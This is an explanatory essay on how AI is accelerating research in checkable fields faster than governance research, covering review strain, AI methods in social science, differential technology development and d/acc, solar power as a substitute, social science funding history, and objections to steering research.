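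Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research vary. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI's help. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that the researchers measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives a cleaner comparison. It randomly assigned people one of two Claude models to help them make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This task was also easy to check, because the program's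 running time can be measured.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and that their length is growing more slowly. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new evaluation.

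Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence for a gap, but it is less certain that the gap is growing, because researchers have measured performance on open-ended tasks only a few times, with changing methods, and METR found improvement on those tasks too.

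### The strain on review

AI can write an unsound paper almost as easily as a sound one, and someone then has to check which is which. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions nevertheless rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

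A limit on the number of papers applies equally to a careful scientist with three good papers and someone who generated three in an afternoon. Mathematics journals could use a better filter by asking for proofs that a computer can check. Referees would then only need to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says and that the result is worth knowing. No equivalent check exists for a study of how a safety law affected laboratories. Reviewers have to assess whether the laboratories were comparable and whether the accident records were complete, which takes as long as it did before AI. If the number of such studies doubles and the number of competent reviewers does not, more mistakes will get through, in fields where many published results already fail to replicate.

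### Can AI produce governance knowledge?

AI has given social scientists some new methods, and the most developed is predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, how people would respond to the material in each experiment. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

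A researcher could use such predictions to choose the five most promising of 500 wordings for a safety warning and test only those on people. But survey experiments were already among the cheapest and quickest in social science. They measure what people say a few minutes after reading something, whereas most governance questions are about what organisations do over several years.

Models are much worse at imitating particular people. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to long questionnaires, then gave the people and their twins the same 19 studies. People's answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with their twins' answers, and the twins varied less than the people did. This matters for institutions because a few unusual people can decide whether a rule works. A laboratory can be unsafe because one employee doesn't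 follow its procedures, even if the average employee does.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues built small artificial societies in which groups of AI agents shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. The best model sustained its resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and success depended heavily on the agents being able to talk to one another. Researchers can run such a simulation dozens of times, which they could never do with the history of a real lake. But the agents learned to behave from human writing, including writing about overfishing, so the results may partly repeat what social scientists already believed.

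Forecasting has an advantage because predictions can eventually be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, ForecastBench, uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error of about a year. Better forecasts could warn officials about a shortage or an outbreak. They are less useful for deciding whether to sign a treaty, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

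Governments have mostly used AI for routine reading. In 2025 the British government's tool Consult sorted more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials. The tool saves time, but it summarizes what people think of a rule and does not assess whether the rule would work.

AI may also help people agree. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that worked in four steps:

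1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. The system drafted several statements that the group might accept, and predicted how each member would rank them.
3. It showed the group the statement with the most predicted support, and the members criticised it.
4. The system wrote a revised statement.

In the study of more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants were strangers with little to lose by agreeing. The American and Soviet negotiators of 1946 understood each other's proposals well enough, but each side refused to give up an advantage first, so better wording would not have helped them much.

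AI also made the persuasion experiments described earlier practical, since a few researchers could hardly have held so many conversations themselves. But the experiments' findings are dual-use.

### A century of research in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress decades of research into years, partly because the cognitive work AI can do is, by its estimate, growing more than 500 times as fast as the human research workforce. In the paper's thought experiment, a century of discoveries arrives in ten years while human thinking and institutions keep their usual speed. Leaders would face a series of decisions as serious as those of the Cold War, with a tenth of the time for each.

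If physics and engineering had moved ten times as fast after the discovery of fission in December 1938, the atomic bomb would have been ready in August 1939. Reconnaissance satellites, which made it possible to verify the 1972 arms control agreements, would have followed in early 1941 instead of 1960. But Stalin would still have been in power until 1953. Governments would have had the means to verify agreements much sooner, but they would have been no more willing to use them.

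MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving such problems to future AI, because some dangers may come before AI is capable or trustworthy enough to help, and some chances to set good rules may pass early.

Critics doubt that research as a whole can speed up so much. AI as Normal Technology cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and nine to test. If AI makes the design stage 100 times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to just over nine, so the whole process is only about a third faster. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on. They suggest asking, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and how regulators could change their procedures.

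Slow testing is a weaker safeguard than it seems because criminals can skip it. A company needs years of trials before it can sell a medicine, but a criminal with a laboratory and the skill to use it can misuse the same biological knowledge without a regulator's approval. The bottleneck described by Amdahl's law may therefore delay the benefits of faster research more than the harms. Cryptography has hardly any physical steps, and AI's recent findings about systems in current use came long before most organisations were ready to replace those systems.

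### Will AI widen the gap or narrow it?

AI will probably widen the gap between fields with automatic checks and research on governance over the next few years. Training and search are getting faster in the fields with automatic checks, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve AI at programming. Nobody earns a comparable amount from knowing how well an inspection regime works. Even where AI produces useful knowledge about governance, officials have to trust it and pass a rule, and somebody has to enforce that rule.

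The more hopeful view is strongest for the parts of governance that already resemble engineering. AI agents could try thousands of ways to cheat a proposed inspection scheme and show its designers which ones work, much as NIST's contestants attacked one another's ciphers. Lawyers could use AI to check a long draft treaty for contradictions. Social scientists could run simulations before an expensive field trial, provided they then compare the predictions with what people did and publish the failures. Over time, this would show which kinds of question the simulations get right.

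They would be least informative about rare crises, such as the discovery of a rival's secret weapons programme, because there are very few past cases to check a prediction against.

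## Proposals to change the order of discovery

If AI speeds up the sciences whose results a computer can check, governance will fall further behind unless somebody deliberately helps it. One proposal is to develop protective technologies sooner, so that people are safer even where governance is poor. The other, which gets much less attention, is to speed up social science so that governance can keep up.

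### Safety, defence and substitution

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the first proposal into advice for governments, charities and companies that fund research. It recommends that they look at a whole portfolio of technologies, identify which ones reduce the risks of others, and try to make those arrive first. This is meant to complement ordinary regulation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), changed the name but kept the three kinds of protective technology. Sandberg's chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, explains how the three kinds differ.

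| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Users resist it. The American military was slow to fit the locks and may have set the codes to zeros |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology alone and limits the harm | A vaccine against a whole family of viruses | Attackers look for a way round it |
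| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | People use it in addition to the risky technology |

Sandberg's best illustration of why order matters is a hypothetical history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Nothing obvious prevented that order, and it might have spared the peoples of the Americas the epidemics that Europeans brought.

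### When delay works, and when money does

Sandberg compares past bans to see which held. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Governments have kept some control over nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to make, and human cloning remains rare because demand is low. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when people can develop something cheaply in a small room and expect large rewards, as with recreational drugs.

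None of these bans was perfect. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans, since a lock is worth having even though a determined burglar can break it. This holds for dangers that grow with the number of people who have access, but much less for something like a mirror organism, where one breach could cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

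Advancing a technology is usually easier than delaying one, because nobody else has to agree. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse, which let Joliot defeat the physicists' secrecy pact, becomes an advantage when the project is good. If each of ten independent funders has a 20% chance of recognising a valuable project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. But if each also has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fund the harmful project. Having many funders therefore helps only if each is much more likely to recognise a good project than to be fooled by a bad one.

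Sandberg expects money to achieve the most in neglected subjects, because researchers learn the most from the first studies, and in subjects where a working technology already exists and can be improved. He adds that an unglamorous subject is often a good sign.

A funder also needs to estimate what a grant would change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and that a new air filter would cut that chance by 30% if every building had one. If half of buildings installed it, the yearly risk would fall by 0.15 percentage points. A grant with a 50% chance of bringing the filter forward by four years would then have an expected benefit of 0.3 percentage points. Most of these numbers are hard to know, and the funder could easily forget to ask who will pay to install the filter and whether it would have arrived just as soon without the grant, in which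 case the benefit is zero.

### Solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels

Sandbrink and colleagues take low-emission energy as their main precedent. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, which converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity. For years the most important customers were satellite builders, who had few alternatives. After the oil crisis of 1973, Japan and the United States funded solar research to reduce their dependence on imported oil. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 went much further by guaranteeing owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, for 20 years. Investors quickly put money into solar installations, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to supply them.

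Solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Sandberg cites the rule of thumb that the price falls by 20% each time total production doubles. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in production, would cut the price to 11% of the original, and ten more would cut it to about 1%. Early buyers therefore make panels cheaper for later buyers. The rule doesn't prove that subsidies caused the whole fall, because lower prices also increase sales, and research and cheap loans to manufacturers also contributed.

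Economists at the research institute RWI put the net cost of Germany's support for solar panels installed from 2000 to 2011 at about €100 billion, which German electricity customers paid. Much of the benefit went to other countries, which could buy panels cheaply without having helped pay for the early ones.

In 2024 solar panels produced about 2,100 terawatt-hours, or 7% of the world's electricity. At the death rates Ritchie calculated for Europe, producing the same electricity from coal would cause roughly 50,000 more deaths a year, and from gas about 6,000 more. But the world burned a record amount of fossil fuel in 2024. Solar power has met part of the growth in demand but has not yet reduced total fossil fuel use, so governments may still need to tax or ban a harmful technology even when it has a good substitute.

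The replacement of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, combined a ban with a search for substitutes. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) recounts that DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, began looking for alternatives more than a decade before governments agreed to phase them out. DuPont could expect to profit from the switch and eventually supported it. Having a substitute available made the ban easier to accept.

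Solar power is a less encouraging precedent for dangers that arrive quickly. Guerra and Agarwal find that the industry took several decades to emerge even after solar cells were on sale. Substitutes also bring risks, and *The low‐carbon risk society* lists 12 trade-offs for solar energy alone.

### Defensive acceleration and who pays for it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress of every kind. Buterin agrees that delay does great harm. He points out that even the world wars look small on a chart of life expectancy beside a century of improvements in food, sanitation and medicine. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right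 direction by itself.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It covers physical protection, defence against disease, computer security and resistance to misinformation. It differs from Sandbrink and colleagues' proposal mainly in its politics. Buterin wants defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, because he fears that a government or company strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December 2026 he criticised a plan for a supposedly safe AI company to gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

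Vitalik Buterin does not rule out delaying AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he proposed legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% in an emergency. Such a cut would need a great deal of central coordination, which is hard to reconcile with the decentralisation that d/acc otherwise favours.

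Funders rarely use the terms d/acc or differential technology development, but several have recently committed money to work that would qualify.

| Funder and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | About $40 million | Technical research on AI safety |
| US National Institutes of Health, May 2025 | $500 million | Vaccines against whole families of viruses |
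| UK AI Security Institute and partners, July 2025 | £15 million | Research on keeping AI systems under control |
| OpenAI's non-profit foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no fixed timetable | Curing diseases, and protection against risks from AI |
| Buterin, January 2026 | 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million | Secure, open-source software and hardware, including some for biotechnology |

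The figures are hard to compare, because some are pledges over an unspecified number of years and the largest also covers ordinary medical research. Protos' *Inside DeFi 002* gives the value of Buterin's pledge, and MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Allocates 16,384 ETH To Support Open-Source, Secure, And Verifiable Ethereum* (2026) reports that he will spend it over several years. Governments can also withdraw support quickly. In August 2025, three months after the NIH announcement, the American health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are useful against a new virus because manufacturers can redesign them unusually fast.

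In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Kevin Owocki (2026) of Gitcoin, an organisation that distributes grants, calls for more capital for d/acc and better ways to identify which projects reduce harm. He has an interest in this conclusion, but funders would have little basis for comparing an air filter with a secure chip.

### Can anyone separate safe science from dangerous science?

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that the distinction is fundamental. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", and gives the example of AI models that design viruses. Doctors want such models because altered viruses can carry genes into a patient's cells. To make a treatment safe and effective, designers must learn to control how a virus spreads, how it avoids the immune system and how often it causes lethal side effects. Someone who can reduce these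 properties can often increase them as well.

Nielsen does not think developers can solve this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out of its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Nielsen expects that others could easily undo this by training the released model further, and that gene therapy companies would have a good commercial reason to. He compares keeping dangerous knowledge out of models to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014.

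The argument that useful and dangerous knowledge cannot be separated is strongest for basic science. Quantum mechanics underlies both computer chips and nuclear weapons, and no committee in 1925 could have approved the science behind one without the science behind the other. The argument is weaker for particular experiments. A study of how immune cells respond to a virus and an attempt to make the virus spread through the air may rely on the same biology, but a funder can pay for the first and refuse the second. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate the danger of experiments like the second because it comes from their defining feature, in this case airborne spread. Some protective technologies also require very little basic science. An engineer can improve an air filter without learning anything that would help someone design a virus.

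If Nielsen is right, funders can achieve only a limited amount by choosing between whole sciences, but they still have considerable influence over applications. The case for defences is also stronger, because deeper understanding will keep producing new dangers.

### Why Congress hesitated over social science

In differential technology development, "technology" usually means machines, vaccines and software, but Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in including methods for designing institutions. The obvious way to get more of those methods is to fund more social science. Congress debated whether to fund social science when it created the National Science Foundation.

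Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which led to the National Science Foundation, did not include the social sciences in its plan. Senator Harley Kilgore and President Truman wanted to include them. Ogburn, who had described cultural lag two decades earlier, was among the social scientists who testified in favour in October 1945. Many natural scientists feared that research on controversial subjects would put the whole agency at risk. In July 1946 the Senate voted 46 to 26 to remove the proposed division of social sciences, after Senator Thomas Hart complained that nobody agreed on what "social sciences" meant. Representative Clarence Brown warned that Congress would reject any agency that let "short-haired women and long-haired men" pry into people's private lives.

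That bill failed in the House, and Truman vetoed another in 1947 because it gave the president too little control over the agency. The 1950 law was a compromise that did not name the social sciences but allowed the foundation to support "other sciences". Congress added the social sciences by name in 1968.

The social sciences still receive a small share of research funding. In recent years the foundation has given its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences about $300 million of its roughly $9 billion budget, a little over 3%. These fields also account for a few per cent of research spending at American universities. A survey costs much less than a particle accelerator, so these figures do not prove neglect. But most of the money goes to subjects unrelated to dangerous technologies, so research on governing those technologies must receive far less than 3%.

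The Trump administration has since cut social research in several agencies:

- In February 2025 the Education Department cancelled research contracts worth about $900 million.
- In March 2025 the Defense Department ended 91 social science studies to save about $30 million in the first year. It had been paying for university research on the causes of conflict, among other security questions.
- From April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,500 grants, many of them in education and the social sciences. In May it announced a plan to abolish its 37 divisions as part of a reorganisation.

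The president also asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by 57%. In January 2026 Congress instead gave it $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before. But restoring funding cannot repair every interrupted study. If a survey that follows the same people for decades misses a year, researchers cannot go back and ask them what they thought at the time.

### Would more money make social science faster?

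More funding speeds up research only where a shortage of money is slowing it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new training course halves the number of infections among laboratory workers. In the American records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, about 0.2% of biosafety level 3 laboratories had an infection each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need about 23,500 laboratory-years in each group. The roughly 290 laboratories in those records would take about 160 years to provide enough data for both groups, however many researchers the government hired.

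If the researchers instead counted near misses, and 20% of laboratories had one each year, about 200 laboratory-years in each group would be enough, and the trial could finish in less than a year and a half. Funding would help, because someone has to record near misses the same way in every laboratory and then check that laboratories with fewer near misses also have fewer infections.

Some valuable research on strategy between states has also been cheap. Wohlstetter's theory of deterrence, for example, mainly required analysts with time to think and access to military information. A government that wanted knowledge about governance to advance faster could begin by paying for such analysts, better accident records and trials of inspection methods. Increasing every social science budget by the same percentage would mostly fund other work.

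### Objections to steering research

People are bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. CFCs were introduced as a safer replacement for ammonia, which had killed people when it leaked from refrigerators.

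Sandberg replies that prediction is easier in some cases, such as when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly finds that risk management works better when people understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. This reply is reasonable for vaccines but poor for general-purpose technologies such as AI. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess whether a project still reduces risk, which would have helped with CFCs.

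Others object that rivals will not wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. The danger is greater between capable and bitter enemies, so better relations can reduce risk even if neither side slows its research. Another model, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggests that penalties that slow unsafe developers usually reduce unsafe behaviour, even if the penalties are fairly inefficient. When the risk of disaster is low, though, very effective penalties can suppress useful innovation. Defensive work avoids much of the problem of rivalry because a country can benefit from its own air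 filters whatever its rivals do.

Buterin is right that delay causes deaths on average, but the number varies enormously between technologies. Thousands of people might die for each year a good vaccine is delayed, while nobody is waiting for a living mirror bacterium. His objection is therefore a good reason to delay only a few technologies, and to check who would have benefited from each.

Defensive technology can also help attackers. A missile shield protects cities, but it might also encourage its owner to strike first, since the shield would then only have to stop the missiles that survived the strike. Nielsen adds that vaccines can help an attacker whose own troops are vaccinated. Even ordinary safety measures can endanger other people. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which protect their occupants but endanger people in small ones. Sharing a defence widely removes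 much of the danger. A vaccine that every country can make gives no attacker an advantage, but a shared missile shield is much harder to imagine. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could build devices that work only when used for defence, which would be valuable if possible.

Finally, whoever decides which technologies count as protective may profit from the decision. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it. Stirling (2014) argues that innovation has no single, self-evident path and that powerful interests tend to present their own path as the only one. He wants the public to help explore several. Investors and existing subsidies already favour some directions, so leaving everything to the market would not be neutral either. But the risk of self-interest is a good reason to prefer many funders who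 publish their reasons over one committee with a master list. Bans need more scrutiny than grants because a bad ban can stop everyone from developing a technology, which can do more harm than wasting money on a bad grant.

### When nobody can slow the field

Many of these objections apply more to delaying research than to speeding up protection. If a field is going to advance at full speed anyway, the only way to shorten the exposure period is to develop protections sooner.

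| Decision | If people can slow the field | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous experiments | Postpone them and study the risk in the meantime | Expect somebody to do them, and control the key materials where possible |
| Protective technology | Take time to find the best design | Install an adequate one first and improve it later |
| Social science | Begin long studies that can finish before the technology arrives | Begin with accident records, emergency exercises and draft laws |
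| International talks | Seek a limit before anyone has an advantage | Seek agreement to share safety methods and report accidents |
| A cautious scientist's career | Refusing to take part may lengthen the delay | Working on safety within the field may do more good |

Under these proposals, when a defence arrives matters more than how good it is. If a dangerous capability is five years away, a filter that removes most viruses and takes three years to install is more useful in the first years of danger than a perfect vaccine that takes ten years to develop. Defences that work against many threats also become more attractive, because nobody can be sure which threat will come first.

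Drafting laws is useful even when no legislature will pass them yet. Nielsen expects that serious accidents would radically change what governments consider realistic, and wants people to have ideas ready before then. Officials who start drafting only after a disaster have to guess what will work.

The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread. Bell Labs, for example, made its solar cell after coal had been powering factories for well over a century.
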